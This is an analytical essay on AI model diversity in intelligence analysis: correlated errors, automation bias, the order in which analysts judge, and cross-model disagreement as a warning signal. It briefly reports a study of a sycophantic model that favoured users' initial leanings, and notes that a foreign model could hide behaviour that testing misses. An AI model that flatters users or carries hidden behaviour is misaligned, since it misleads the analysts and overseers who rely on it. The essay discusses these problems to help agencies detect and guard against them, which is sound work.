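Retraining helps when some training runs go wrong by chance, but it does little if the data lack the needed information. Suppose one report in 1,000 describes an unusual way of buying centrifuge parts, and a model can learn to recognize the method only from an example. A random set of 1,000 reports has a 37% chance of containing no examples, in which case every model trained on it will miss the method. The developer would need about 3,000 reports to cut that chance to 5%, and about 4,600 to cut it to 1%. Cohen and colleagues proved that, for some problems, every training method needs more data to make failure less likely.

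They also proved a more encouraging result for training methods with two properties. The method must usually be right about the case in question, and its prediction must depend mainly on random choices made during training, with little effect from which examples happened to be in the data. For most sets of training data, the chance that all k models fail is then at most:

(2q + √ρ)ᵏ

Here q is the chance that one training run gets the case wrong, and ρ is an upper bound on how often the prediction changes when the data change but the random choices stay the same. If q is 5% and ρ is 1%, the limit is 4% for two models and 0.8% for three. These limits hold for at least 90% of possible training sets.

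An agency can't assume that a commercial frontier model meets these conditions. The result is also about retraining a model, which is very different from asking a finished model the same question twice. Cohen and colleagues conclude that training on separate data is usually more practical than meeting the conditions, which can require far more data.

Training models on separate data can help even when the total amount of data is fixed. Research shows that when two models are trained on different halves of the data, the guaranteed upper limit on how often both fail together can be lower than the limit on how often one model trained on all the data fails. This result assumes that a perfectly accurate rule is among those the models can learn. Without that assumption, both models may make the same mistake despite learning from different halves.

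Two agencies that tune the same base model could therefore use different examples, but this would not remove a blind spot in the base model. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the base model has a blind spot on a subject. Each tuned version independently gets a question on that subject wrong 80% of the time if the blind spot exists and 5% of the time if it doesn't. Two agencies that share the base model would both be wrong 6.6% of the time. If they used separately trained base models with the same risks, both would be wrong only 1.6% of the time. The difference between these two rates is again a variance, as in the formula of Eckhardt and Lee, but here it is a variance across possible base models.

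No mix of models can supply a fact that is missing from all their training data and documents. The agency needs new evidence to find it, such as from an inspection or another informant.

### Three ways to distribute models among agencies

Agencies can each use a different model, all use several models, or all use one main model and a challenger, which is a second model from another developer that checks the main model's work. To compare these arrangements, suppose three agencies follow whatever their models conclude on the same 1,000 questions. Suppose also that models Y and Z are both wrong on 40 questions, and that models X, Y and Z are all wrong on 20.

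| Arrangement | Mistakes that no answer contradicts | Questions with a visible disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| X at every agency | 100 | 0 |
| One model per agency | 20 | 180 |
| All models at every agency, only the majority answer reported | 90 | 0 |
| All models at every agency, every answer reported | 20 | 180 |
| X at every agency, with Z as challenger | 30 | 160 |

Giving each agency its own model fits competitive analysis best. Each agency can form its view without seeing another model's answer, and none has to maintain several systems. There are more agencies than developers of frontier models, but only agencies that judge the same questions need different models. However, one agency has to accept the weakest model, and each depends on a single supplier. Agencies may also drift back to the same model, since each would individually do better with the most accurate one.

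If every agency has all the models, analysts can compare answers and keep working if a supplier withdraws. This arrangement is the most expensive and can still produce an analytic monoculture. If software reports only the majority answer, all three agencies will make the same 90 mistakes, as many as Y makes alone. Staff may also choose the same default model and ignore the rest.

A challenger gives most of the benefit for less money. Z exposes 70 of X's 100 mistakes, and adding Y would expose only 10 more. However, the 30 mistakes that X and Z share would reach every agency. One agency could use Z as its main model and X as the challenger, so that its analysts begin with a different draft, but the same 30 mistakes would still reach them.

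Engineers have built systems that compare two programs and respond automatically when they disagree. Knight and Leveson describe an Airbus A310 control system that disconnected if its two programs differed by more than a set amount, and Swedish railway software that turned signals red when its two programs disagreed. An intelligence agency has no automatic safe response when its models disagree, so someone has to examine the disagreement.

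### Cost, security and the case for one model

An agency can use a challenger model to check only key judgments, not every translation or summary, but it still has to pay to install the model, test it and train staff. *AI in Government*, a 2025 blog post by prue, recommends requiring the most diversity where mistakes would be most serious, including in national security. It also recommends using a variety of contractors, because one company's software can carry the same weakness into several agencies.

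The post's main precedent is a Pentagon policy from the 1960s to the 1980s that required at least two factories to be able to make critical computer chips. This protected the military against losing a supplier. But two factories making the same chip can reproduce the same design mistake, so the policy is a better precedent for reducing reliance on one supplier than for reducing shared mistakes.

Security approval may limit the choice more than price does. Each additional model is another target for attackers and another system for security staff to inspect. If a classified network has only two approved models, an agency may have to accept a pair that often fail on the same questions. The agency could first test candidates on unclassified past questions, then seek approval for the one that exposes the most mistakes. Those results may not carry over to secret reporting, so the agency would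 need to test the pair again after approval.

Foreign open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are a difficult case. They may have learned from different languages and sources, and an agency can run them on its own computers without sending data abroad. In the Polymarket test by Li and colleagues, errors from Claude and the Chinese model Qwen were less correlated than errors from two Claude models. But the test did not show whether a model's country of origin mattered more than its developer.

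A foreign model could also have learned its government's account of the subjects that agencies study, or contain hidden behavior that testing fails to find. Running it on an agency's computer would not remove either risk. If its developer trained it on American models' outputs, it might be less different from them than it appears. The safest use is to run it on an isolated computer with past unclassified questions and measure which mistakes the approved models share. Agencies should not use its answers in current assessments without separate approval.

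There is a good case for using only one well-tested model. Security staff can concentrate on it, and analysts can learn its weaknesses. In the programming tests by Nogueira and colleagues, GPT-OSS alone was right 98% of the time, while the strongest pair of models was right 97% of the time under majority voting. If an agency wants a single answer and has no one to review disagreements, the best model may do better than any mixture.

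That result applies less to a challenger, because a challenger can expose a mistake without having a vote. One model is enough for routine work where mistakes are easy to correct. For a judgment that could affect a decision about war, a second model is worth adding if it exposes enough of the first one's mistakes and someone can investigate them. When several agencies make that judgment separately, they should also use different main models, unless the alternatives are much less accurate.

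Two models chosen because their mistakes differ can gradually become more alike as they are tested and corrected. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how fixing the faults found in testing makes each program more reliable but may leave the programs less diverse. The same could happen to AI models if developers correct them against the same public tests, because the remaining mistakes would be the ones those tests miss. Agencies should therefore keep some test questions private and use them to check whether the models still make different mistakes.

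## Keeping analysts' judgments independent of the model

If two agencies' models make the same mistake, the agencies will share it only if both fail to catch it. An analyst who knows the subject may reject a wrong answer, and a reviewer may catch what the analyst missed. How often they do so depends partly on the stage at which analysts use the model.

### Three ways a model can influence a judgment

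A model can select what the analyst reads, draft the judgment, or review it afterward. The CIA's planned AI coworkers could do all three, since they would find patterns in data and help draft and check assessments, according to Hoodline's *CIA Taps AI Office Mates To Help Spies Sift Secrets Faster* (2026).

A model's influence is most visible in drafting, where the analyst can see its sentence, disagree with it and rewrite it. But the draft still gives the analyst a starting point, and it can hide whose reasoning the reader is seeing. Morteza Dehghani, a computer scientist quoted in Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (2026), warned that text from a model "washes away signals about who the author is." Dehghani also thought such text could discourage experienced analysts from using the intuitive reasoning that helps them spot rare exceptions.

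When a model reviews a draft, the analyst can't see which problems it missed. If it raises five small points about wording but misses a false assumption, the analyst may take the lack of an objection as a sign that the assumption is sound.

A model's selection of reports is its hardest influence to notice, because analysts can't dispute a report they never saw. If an analyst in 2002 had used a search tool that found the known fabricator's report on Iraq's mobile factories but missed DIA's warning about him, the results would have looked complete. If several agencies had used the same tool, all of them could have missed the warning, and reading the results carefully wouldn't have helped.

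Selection can also become more biased over time. *The AI Learns to Lie to Please You*, a paper on feedback loops in systems that recommend reports to intelligence analysts, describes how this can happen without AI. When policymakers keep asking about the same subjects, agencies concentrate on them and produce so much reporting that those subjects seem more important than they are.

The same technology could also widen what analysts read. According to *LLMs to Fill the Void*, an American research program called REASON, launched in 2023, aims to point analysts to relevant evidence they haven't considered, including evidence against their view. It also checks the logic of their arguments.

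### Whether forecasters moved toward the models

In Study 1, Spiro compared the errors of three models. In Study 2, Spiro looked for signs that people had absorbed the models' forecasts, using 179 Metaculus questions that opened before June 2022 and resolved after June 2023. People were therefore forecasting these questions both before and after OpenAI launched ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. For each question, Spiro compared the community's last forecast before November 2022 with its first forecast after February 1, 2023.

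The community had moved in the models' direction, with a correlation of 0.20. But forecasts tend to improve as events unfold, so people and models could have approached the same answer separately. To remove this effect, Spiro fitted the equation:

change in forecast = constant + β₁ × (outcome − earlier forecast) + β₂ × (model forecast − earlier forecast)

Here β₁ measures movement toward the truth, and β₂ measures any additional pull toward the models. The estimate of β₂ was 0.023, so if the models' forecast was 10 percentage points above the community's, the community would have moved up by an extra 0.23 points. The estimate was too small to distinguish from zero (p = 0.36).

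A study this large would detect a true pull of that size (0.023) only about 23% of the time. Spiro suggested that about 500 questions would raise this to 80%, but the reported standard error implies that it would take about 1,300.

The confidence interval runs from −0.027 to 0.073. At the upper end, the community would have moved only about 7% of the way to the models' forecast, so this is fairly good evidence that the forecast had not strongly influenced the Metaculus community as a whole by early 2023.

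It is much weaker evidence about analysts today. The second forecast came about two months after ChatGPT's launch, when few forecasters may have been using it. Spiro also collected the AI forecasts in 2025, from models that nobody could have consulted in February 2023. Metaculus reports a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts, and a median may hardly move if only a minority of forecasters copy a model.

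These forecasters were also unusually skilled. Their Brier score on the larger set of 568 questions was 0.084, compared with 0.161 for the best model, so they had good reason to trust their own judgment. Analysts may defer more to a model if they are new to a subject or if the model outperforms most people.

### Whether people who use the same model converge

An experiment can test for influence more directly by giving a model to some people and not to others. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) did this with 1,500 people and 30 tasks, including forecasting the stock market and updating a belief after new evidence. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then chatted with an AI model before deciding, and the others decided without one.

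The model was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for a user's initial leaning than against it. Chatting with it still narrowed the gap between people with opposite leanings by 0.22 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom predicted that it would push people apart. A version that they made more sycophantic also narrowed the gap, but by less.

Agencies therefore can't count on a flattering model to preserve their disagreements. But some of this convergence was probably useful. On tasks with a correct answer, the chat improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations, and people converged more when the model's output included a number close to the correct answer. The experiment did not measure whether people who used the model made more of the same mistakes as each other, which is what matters for competitive analysis.

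*Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) describes a similar trade-off in an earlier writing experiment, where ChatGPT made individual stories more creative but reduced the variety among them. Analysts' papers could also become more alike in style while reaching different conclusions, so an assessor should compare their judgments and reasons rather than their wording.

*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) cites a preregistered study in which an AI assistant improved people's forecasts even when the researchers had instructed it to be overconfident. The forecasters could still have shared the errors that remained.

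### How often people accept wrong advice

Some of the clearest experiments on professionals come from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports one in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

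Training in AI does not fully protect people from a model's errors either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate a model's output. All could consult ChatGPT's recommendations on six invented cases, and about 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Half of the physicians were offered recommendations with errors planted in three of the cases, and their diagnostic scores were 14 percentage points lower than those of physicians offered error-free recommendations. No group worked without ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether the flawed advice was worse than none.

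People seem to resist wrong advice better when they have already answered. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked 236 U.S. Army cadets at West Point to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. The cadets answered first, then received advice and could change their answers. In the trials the researchers analyzed, including those in which the AI was right, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer 3.9% of the time, compared with 9% for members of the public of similar age and education. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8% and 18%.

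The cadets also rejected correct AI advice in 44% of the analyzed trials, about as often as the public did. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as well tested, whether it was an AI or a person. An agency that tells its analysts a model has passed every test should therefore expect them to defer to it more.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) found similar caution in ten datasets, including medical diagnoses and judgments of whether news headlines were true. When people were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer 80% of the time. But when the AI was right and they were wrong, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time.

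The studies differ in their tasks, participants and stakes as well as in when people saw the advice, so they don't prove that answering first caused the lower rates. Expertise also seems to matter. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output, in nine studies and not in four. The evidence was much weaker when experts did a task from their own work.

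Soldiers may even be too skeptical of AI. *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026) reprints the abstract of an experiment in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real targeting system. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, by one of the researchers (Shereshevsky, 2026), says they found no evidence of automation bias. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the system. This preference could be a problem if officers sign papers that a model drafted, because readers may then trust the model's judgment as they would an officer's.

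A trial with real patients also found little sign of copying. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, some specialists received reports from a chatbot before seeing patients, and a classifier could barely tell their notes from those of specialists who received none. The comparison covered all the notes, so it could have missed copying that occurred mainly when a report was wrong.

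Most of these experiments concern advice that people could see, so there is much less evidence about models that select what analysts read, although that influence is the hardest to notice. Kahn and colleagues could not test for errors of omission, where someone overlooks a problem because the system did not flag it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that users of older automated systems in aviation made such errors.

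No published experiment appears to have measured how often intelligence analysts accept a frontier model's wrong judgment, or whether analysts who share a model make more of the same mistakes. Existing studies of analysts address other questions. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether brief training helped analysts recognize AI-generated images. *Evaluating Automated Summarization with Analyst Memories* (2025) compared automatic summaries of documents with what analysts remembered of them a day later.

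### What judging first can preserve

Whether analysts judge before or after seeing the model's answer could matter, even if they all see the same model in the end. Suppose, for example, that two analysts and a model are each wrong on 200 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and their errors are unrelated. Assume that analysts who judge first then respond to the model as people did in Berger and colleagues' data. Assume that analysts who start from the model's answer each keep it without further thought on 60% of questions, chosen separately for each analyst, and judge independently on the rest.

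| How the analysts work | Mistakes by each analyst | Mistakes both make | Each analyst's mistakes that comparison exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the model | 200 | 40 | 160 |
| Judge first, then see the model | 178 | 40 | 138 |
| Start from the model's answer | 200 | 98 | 102 |

Forming a judgment before seeing the model's answer makes each analyst more accurate without adding to the mistakes analysts share. Starting from the model's answer more than doubles those shared mistakes and leaves each analyst no more accurate. The 60% rate is an assumption, and an agency would have to measure its own.

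The example also overstates people's independence, because the same questions often mislead both people and models. Berger and colleagues tested a procedure in which a person and an AI answer separately, and a second person settles any disagreement without seeing the AI's answer. When the first person was right and the AI was wrong, the second person agreed with the AI 53% of the time. Overall, the procedure was about 4 percentage points more accurate than giving people advice, but it was about 12 points less accurate on cases the AI got wrong. Agencies should therefore keep reviewing important judgments even when an analyst and a model agree.

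### A working order

An agency can apply these findings by controlling when each person sees the model's work:

1. **Read the evidence.** The analyst reads the most important reports in the original and a random sample of those that the model left out. Suppose the model sets aside 900 reports, of which 9 matter. A sample of 100 has about a two-in-three chance of containing at least one of the 9.
2. **Record a judgment.** The analyst writes down an answer, a probability, the main reasons and what evidence would change their mind. The software saves this with the time and only then shows the model's answer.
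3. **Compare it with the model's.** The analyst can revise the judgment but must explain any change, and the agency keeps both versions. The model can then help write the paper, provided that the analyst checks that the draft still expresses the same judgment and probability.
4. **Exchange drafts between agencies.** No agency sees another's conclusion until each has fixed its own draft. They can exchange reports and technical data from the start.
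5. **Review with a different model.** The reviewer reads the draft and notes objections before opening comments from a model other than the one that helped with the draft.

In the third step, analysts should see the model's answer before its full reasoning. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) found that an AI's reasoning could displace what participants knew themselves, even though they had made their own decisions before seeing its recommendation. Showing several models at once carries a similar risk. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) found in *More Isn't Always Better* that people who had already given their own answers still relied too heavily on a panel of AI advisers when the panel largely agreed.

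The fourth step separates evidence from conclusions so that agencies can share evidence without copying each other's conclusions. If the ground intelligence center had seen the Energy Department's rocket dimensions early, for example, its work on Iraq's aluminum tubes would have been better and no less independent. Sharing conclusions, however, can reduce independence. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) found that groups of AI agents lost more of their diversity of opinion when they exchanged views than when the same agents worked alone, and that much of the loss came early. The agents lost 44% of their diversity even without exchanging views, so keeping drafts apart would not undo the effect of a shared model.

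Two studies support using a different model for review. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025), three different frontier models improved their forecasts by reviewing one another's, while identical models did not. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested 72 physicians who could consult ChatGPT on six cases, three of which contained planted errors. Some physicians also saw a note about ChatGPT's general accuracy and a warning light based on ratings from three models of different families. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, although the trial can't separate the effects of the note and the light.

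The software should also make it as easy to reject the model's suggestion as to accept it. In *Bias in the Loop*, 2,784 people checked figures that an AI had extracted from company reports. They were less likely to correct a wrong figure when doing so took extra effort, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

Saved judgments would also let an agency measure the model's influence. If an analyst starts at 30%, sees the model's 70% and moves to 40%, they have moved a quarter of the way. Once outcomes are known, the agency can compare how far analysts moved when the model was right with how far they moved when it was wrong. For questions that take years to resolve, the agency could plant errors in training exercises, as the researchers did with the physicians.

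Analysts may undermine a rule that they record their own judgment before consulting the model. Some may consult it first on a personal account, and others may enter a careless first answer because they expect the model to correct it. Managers can look for first judgments that almost always match the model's, or that appear seconds after the analyst opens the file. They shouldn't penalize analysts for changing their minds after seeing the model's answer, since that would encourage analysts to ignore good advice.

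### The cost in time, and when the order cannot be kept

Recording a judgment takes little time once an analyst has read the evidence. If it takes 30 minutes, an agency that writes 100 key judgments a month would spend 50 hours a month on it. Reading the original reports takes much longer and uses up some of the time that AI summaries save. If agencies exchange drafts only after each has settled its own, they must also all wait for the slowest.

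Settling disagreements takes additional time. In the data that Berger and colleagues analyzed, the person and the AI disagreed in 20% to 49% of cases. At those rates, if a second analyst needed two hours for each disagreement, the same 100 judgments would require another 40 to 98 hours a month. An agency can limit the extra time by using the full sequence only for key judgments and letting analysts start from the model's work on routine summaries.

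Urgent warning is the clearest exception. If a model detects signs of a missile launch that could happen within the hour, nobody should delay the alert to collect separate opinions. The agency can state in the alert that the model's assessment came first. Meanwhile, an analyst who hasn't seen that assessment can look at the original images and give a quick probability. Agreement from other agencies should not count as confirmation if they are repeating the alert or using the same model.

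Analysts also cannot fully follow the order when the question comes from the model, for example when it flags an unusual pattern of purchases that no analyst had noticed. The analyst then knows the model's hypothesis before forming a view. A manager can give a second analyst the purchase records and a neutral question, such as what the buyer is probably making, without mentioning the hypothesis.

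Small offices may have only one specialist on a subject, and a classified network may have only one approved model. The specialist can still record a judgment before using the model, but the reviewer should work without AI rather than use the model that helped with the draft.

Not every short deadline is an emergency. Even the rushed 2002 estimate on Iraq left enough time for every agency to write down its judgment before seeing the common draft. Agencies should record each exception and the reason for it. If they label a third of their estimates urgent, exceptions have become routine, and readers should give less weight to agreement among those estimates.

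## Using disagreement between models as a warning

Comparing two models can alert an agency to a possible mistake before anyone knows the correct answer. The warning sign is cross-model disagreement, a difference between the answers, probabilities or reasons that the models give to the same question. Checking a model's own confidence doesn't require a second model, but it works worst on the mistakes an agency most needs to catch.

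### Why a model's own confidence misses confident errors

An agency can gauge a model's confidence by asking the model to rate it, or by repeating the question to see whether the answer changes. Neither method reveals the error when the model gives the same wrong answer every time and rates its confidence as high.

*When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) studied such errors using documents that give familiar words special meanings. In one contract, "Trademarks" meant only the names listed in an exhibit, and another clause told a distributor to report misuse of the Trademarks. A model that saw the second clause without the definition gave the wrong answer when asked about a similar name that was not on the list, and nothing in the clause suggested that information was missing.

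In their main test, DeepSeek V4 Flash answered 761 four-option questions about invented vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group. Without the definitions, it got 229 wrong. The researchers then had it answer each question ten more times. On 93 of the 229, it gave the same wrong answer all ten times, and a majority vote was still wrong on 142.

The researchers scored each warning signal by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a stronger warning than a randomly chosen right one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. On 456 of the questions, variation among the ten answers and the model's stated confidence both scored about 0.62. For common words with a new meaning, variation scored only 0.56 and stated confidence only 0.46. Models drafted the questions and answer keys, and some were faulty, but removing the faulty ones the researchers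 found did not change the count of 93.

Other tests found similar results. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analyzed 50 answers from GPT-4.1 to each of a set of graduate-level science questions. When at least 80% of the answers matched, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a model that runs on users' own devices and found that its stated confidence averaged about 99%, so it could give almost no warning of wrong answers.

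Foreign officials and weapons engineers also use ordinary words in special senses. A model could therefore misread an intercepted message and report high confidence in the result.

### Scoring one model's answer with another

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, use a second model to score the first model's answer, without having the second model write its own. The method has four steps:

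1. The first model answers the question.
2. The second model receives the question and the answer. For each token (a word or part of a word) in the answer, it calculates the probability that it would have given to that token.
3. Software combines these probabilities into one number, the cross-model perplexity.
4. If the number is high, the answer goes to a reviewer or a stronger model.

For an answer of T tokens, to which the second model gives probabilities p₁ to p_T, the formula is:

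cross-model perplexity = 1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T)^(1/T)

If the answer is a single token and the second model gives it a probability of 80%, the perplexity is 1.25. If the probability is 2%, the perplexity is 50. In the paper's illustration, a Llama model answers that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, but the correct year is 1941. A Qwen model gives "1942" a low probability, so the perplexity is high and the answer is flagged.

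Their other measure, cross-model entropy, shows how widely the second model spreads its probability over all possible tokens, regardless of which one the first model wrote. At each position it is −Σ p log p, and the software averages this over the answer. If the second model puts 97% on "1941," the answer "1942" has high perplexity but low entropy. Entropy is more useful when the second model gives no token a clearly higher probability than the rest, because the answer may then have little support.

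Gorbett and Jana tested seven small models on exam questions from 57 subjects (MMLU), trivia (TriviaQA) and school math problems (GSM8K). Across the 15 pairs of models reported for the exam questions, cross-model perplexity had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own entropy. In every reported pair, the second model was more than 5 percentage points more accurate than the first.

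| Warning signal | Exam questions | Trivia with a passage to read | Trivia without a passage | Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model's own entropy | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Cross-model perplexity | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Cross-model entropy | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Second model answers too, and software compares the answers | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.90 |

The simplest method, in the last row, did best on all four tests. It costs more because the second model has to write an answer every time. That matters to a company handling millions of requests, but hardly at all to an agency checking 100 key judgments a month. The method also works with hosted models that don't provide token probabilities, and it is less likely to flag an answer just because of its wording.

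These scores may overstate what an agency would gain. In some pairs, the second model was far better than the first, so a disagreement usually meant the weaker model was wrong. An agency would more often compare two models of similar ability. Some evenly matched pairs did well on the exam questions, but on the trivia questions with a passage, cross-model perplexity scored 0.42 for one pair, which is worse than chance. Gorbett and Jana explain that the signal fails when the second model has the same gaps in its knowledge as the first.

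### Separating disagreement from inconsistency

A model may differ from others simply because its own answers vary. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, separate the two effects. They ask several models the same question more than once and score how similar each pair of answers is in meaning, where 1 means the same. They then calculate:

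- **Variation within the model:** 1 minus the average similarity among its own answers.
- **Total uncertainty:** 1 minus the average similarity between its answers and those of the comparison models.
- **Disagreement between models:** total uncertainty minus variation within the model.

Suppose a model always gives the same date for a missile test, and its answers have an average similarity of 0.3 to those of the other models. Its own variation is 0 and the total uncertainty is 0.7, so all of it comes from disagreement between models. If the similarity among its own answers were 0.4, its own variation would be 0.6, leaving 0.1 for disagreement between models.

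The main experiment used five small models, with 7 to 9 billion weights each, on ten tasks, including answering questions, math, translation and summarizing. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers used ten answers per question, either all from one model or two from each of the five. On every task, total uncertainty was better on average at separating right answers from wrong ones. The largest gain in AUROC was 0.15, on questions that require combining facts from several documents.

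Disagreement between models also helped identify confident errors. Among the 5% of answers that varied least within the model, models disagreed significantly more on wrong answers than on right ones. On a test of short factual questions, total uncertainty scored 0.70 for GPT-4o, compared with 0.59 for the model's own variation. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it scored 0.58, compared with 0.53, which is still a weak signal.

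The method works best when a question has one correct answer that models would phrase similarly. It did poorly on summaries of news articles, because two good summaries can differ.

### How far these tests are from intelligence questions

Most of the test questions have a known answer, and nobody is trying to deceive the model. An intelligence question may have several defensible answers, the evidence may be incomplete, and there may be no outcome for years. Disagreement was less informative for summarizing, which is one of the test tasks closest to drafting an assessment. The models tested were also small or are now old.

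Models may agree too readily when a task requires interpretation. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models classified why students went wrong in 100 excerpts from math tutoring. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored 0.76 to 0.78 with one another but only 0.52 to 0.60 with the human consensus. People can also misjudge a student's reasoning, but comparing the models only with one another would have missed many of their disagreements with people. Judging a foreign leader's intentions is probably more like this task than like answering trivia.

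The evidence is more encouraging for problems with definite answers. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that agreement among models from different families identified correct answers better than repeated answers from a single model, with gains of up to 20 percentage points on a math contest. When models from different families are wrong, they often give different answers, so agreement is evidence that the answer is correct. None of these studies measured how often disagreement exposes a wrong intelligence judgment.

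### An example with 1,000 questions

Suppose two models answer 1,000 questions with four options each. Each model gets 100 wrong, including 60 that both get wrong. They choose the same wrong answer on 36 of those 60, or 60%, which matches the rate Kim and colleagues found on the Helm leaderboard. In a much smaller comparison of GPT-4.1 and three Claude models, Ding found that pairs of models chose the same wrong option on 50% to 71% of the questions both got wrong. Each pair had only 12 to 15 such questions.

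Comparing the answers flags 104 questions:

- 40 on which only X is wrong
- 40 on which only Y is wrong
- 24 on which both are wrong but give different answers

The comparison flags 64 of X's 100 errors and misses the 36 where both models gave the same wrong answer. If X wrote the judgments under review, the 40 questions that only Y got wrong are false alarms, because they trigger reviews of correct judgments. A reviewer also can't assume that one of the models is right, because both are wrong on 24 of the flagged questions.

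On yes-or-no questions, two wrong answers always match, so comparing the models' answers catches only 40 of X's 100 errors and misses the 60 that both models make. If the models' errors were independent, both would be wrong on only about 10 questions. If those questions had four options and the models chose wrong answers at random, they would give the same wrong answer on about 3 of them.

| Questions and errors | Flagged | X's errors caught | X's errors missed | False alarms | Chance that X is wrong when the models agree |
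|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four options, overlapping errors | 104 | 64 | 36 | 40 | 4.0% |
| Four options, independent errors | 187 | 97 | 3 | 90 | 0.4% |
| Yes or no, overlapping errors | 80 | 40 | 60 | 40 | 6.5% |
| Yes or no, independent errors | 180 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 1.2% |

The last column shows the chance that X is wrong when Y agrees with it. X is wrong 10% of the time overall, and agreement from Y on a four-option question lowers that to 4%. This is some reassurance, but a reader who assumed the models' errors were independent would expect 0.4%, about a tenth of the actual risk. Overlapping errors also produce fewer warnings, which managers could easily mistake for a sign of good work.

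The yes-or-no result is close to what Gorbett and colleagues measured on true-or-false claims. With their classifiers, a second model disagreed with the more accurate one on an average of 39% to 43% of the latter's mistakes on false claims. When they used the models' ordinary answers on three of their datasets, typically 8% to 37% of the claims both models accepted were false, after adjusting for the models' tendency to say yes.

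Disagreement between models is therefore a reason to recheck their answers, while agreement is only weak reassurance. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), which tested models on software tasks, describes the same asymmetry. The project first found a faulty code translation that had gone undetected when a second model, tried only to save money, behaved differently from the first. But two models can differ when both are right, if a task has more than one good solution.

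### What to compare in an analysis

Two models can reach the same conclusion but give it different probabilities and support it with different arguments. The software should therefore prompt each model, in a separate session, for its probability, the reports it relied on most, the assumptions it needed and the other explanations it considered.

The assessor should compare two probabilities by their odds, because the gap in percentage points can mislead. Moving from 45% to 54% multiplies the odds by 1.4, while moving from 1% to 10% multiplies them by 11. Both gaps are nine points, but the second could turn a remote possibility into something a government prepares for.

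Some gaps only reflect how a model usually scores. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) had models from seven developers score 1,946 transcripts of companies' calls with financial analysts for qualities such as optimism and clarity. About a third of the variation in scores came from steady differences between models, such as one always scoring higher than another. Another third came from differences between transcripts that the models agreed on, and the rest came from models responding differently to particular transcripts. If Y's probabilities usually run eight points above X's, an eight-point gap is normal, and a gap of zero may be worth checking.

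Comparing the evidence can reveal agreement that rests on incompatible reasons, like the agreement between the CIA and the Energy Department on Iraq's nuclear program. Comparing only their conclusions would have missed this. Boustanifar and Mansouri found something similar when models rated how positive the executives sounded. The models' scores were strongly correlated (0.85), but their written justifications were less alike, and models sometimes cited the same feature of a text to support opposite ratings.

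A model's stated reasons may not be what determined its answer. To check, the assessor can remove some reports and run the model again. If removing one informant's reports lowers model X's probability from 80% to 40% but leaves model Y's at 80%, the two models rely on different evidence, whatever their stated reasons.

The assessor should compare the models' assumptions in the same way. If X treats a government's denial as a cover story and Y treats it as possible evidence, the agency should debate that difference, even if both models conclude that a weapons program probably exists.

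Omitted explanations are harder to see. The assessor can merge the two models' lists and ask each model, in a new session, to give every explanation a probability. Suppose models X and Y both think a shipment of tubes is for centrifuges, but only Y mentions rockets. If X then gives rockets 25%, its first answer left out a serious possibility. Long lists will nearly always differ somewhere, so the assessor should ignore explanations that both models consider very unlikely.

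### Measuring random variation first

Two runs of the same model can disagree, so an agency needs to know how often that happens before it treats a difference between models as a warning. *MARO* (2026) cites research showing that outputs can vary even with the usual randomness settings turned off.

How much repeated forecasts vary depends on the model. In *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026), four models forecast whether cancer trials would be completed. Repeated forecasts for a trial typically had a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points. But DeepSeek's forecasts jumped between 0% and 100% for 21% of the 150 trials with repeated forecasts. An agency that ran DeepSeek only once could mistake this variation for disagreement with another model. Forecasts can be steadier on other tasks. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) made three forecasts for each of 6,075 survey responses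 and found that about 96% of the variation came from differences between the responses rather than between repeated forecasts.

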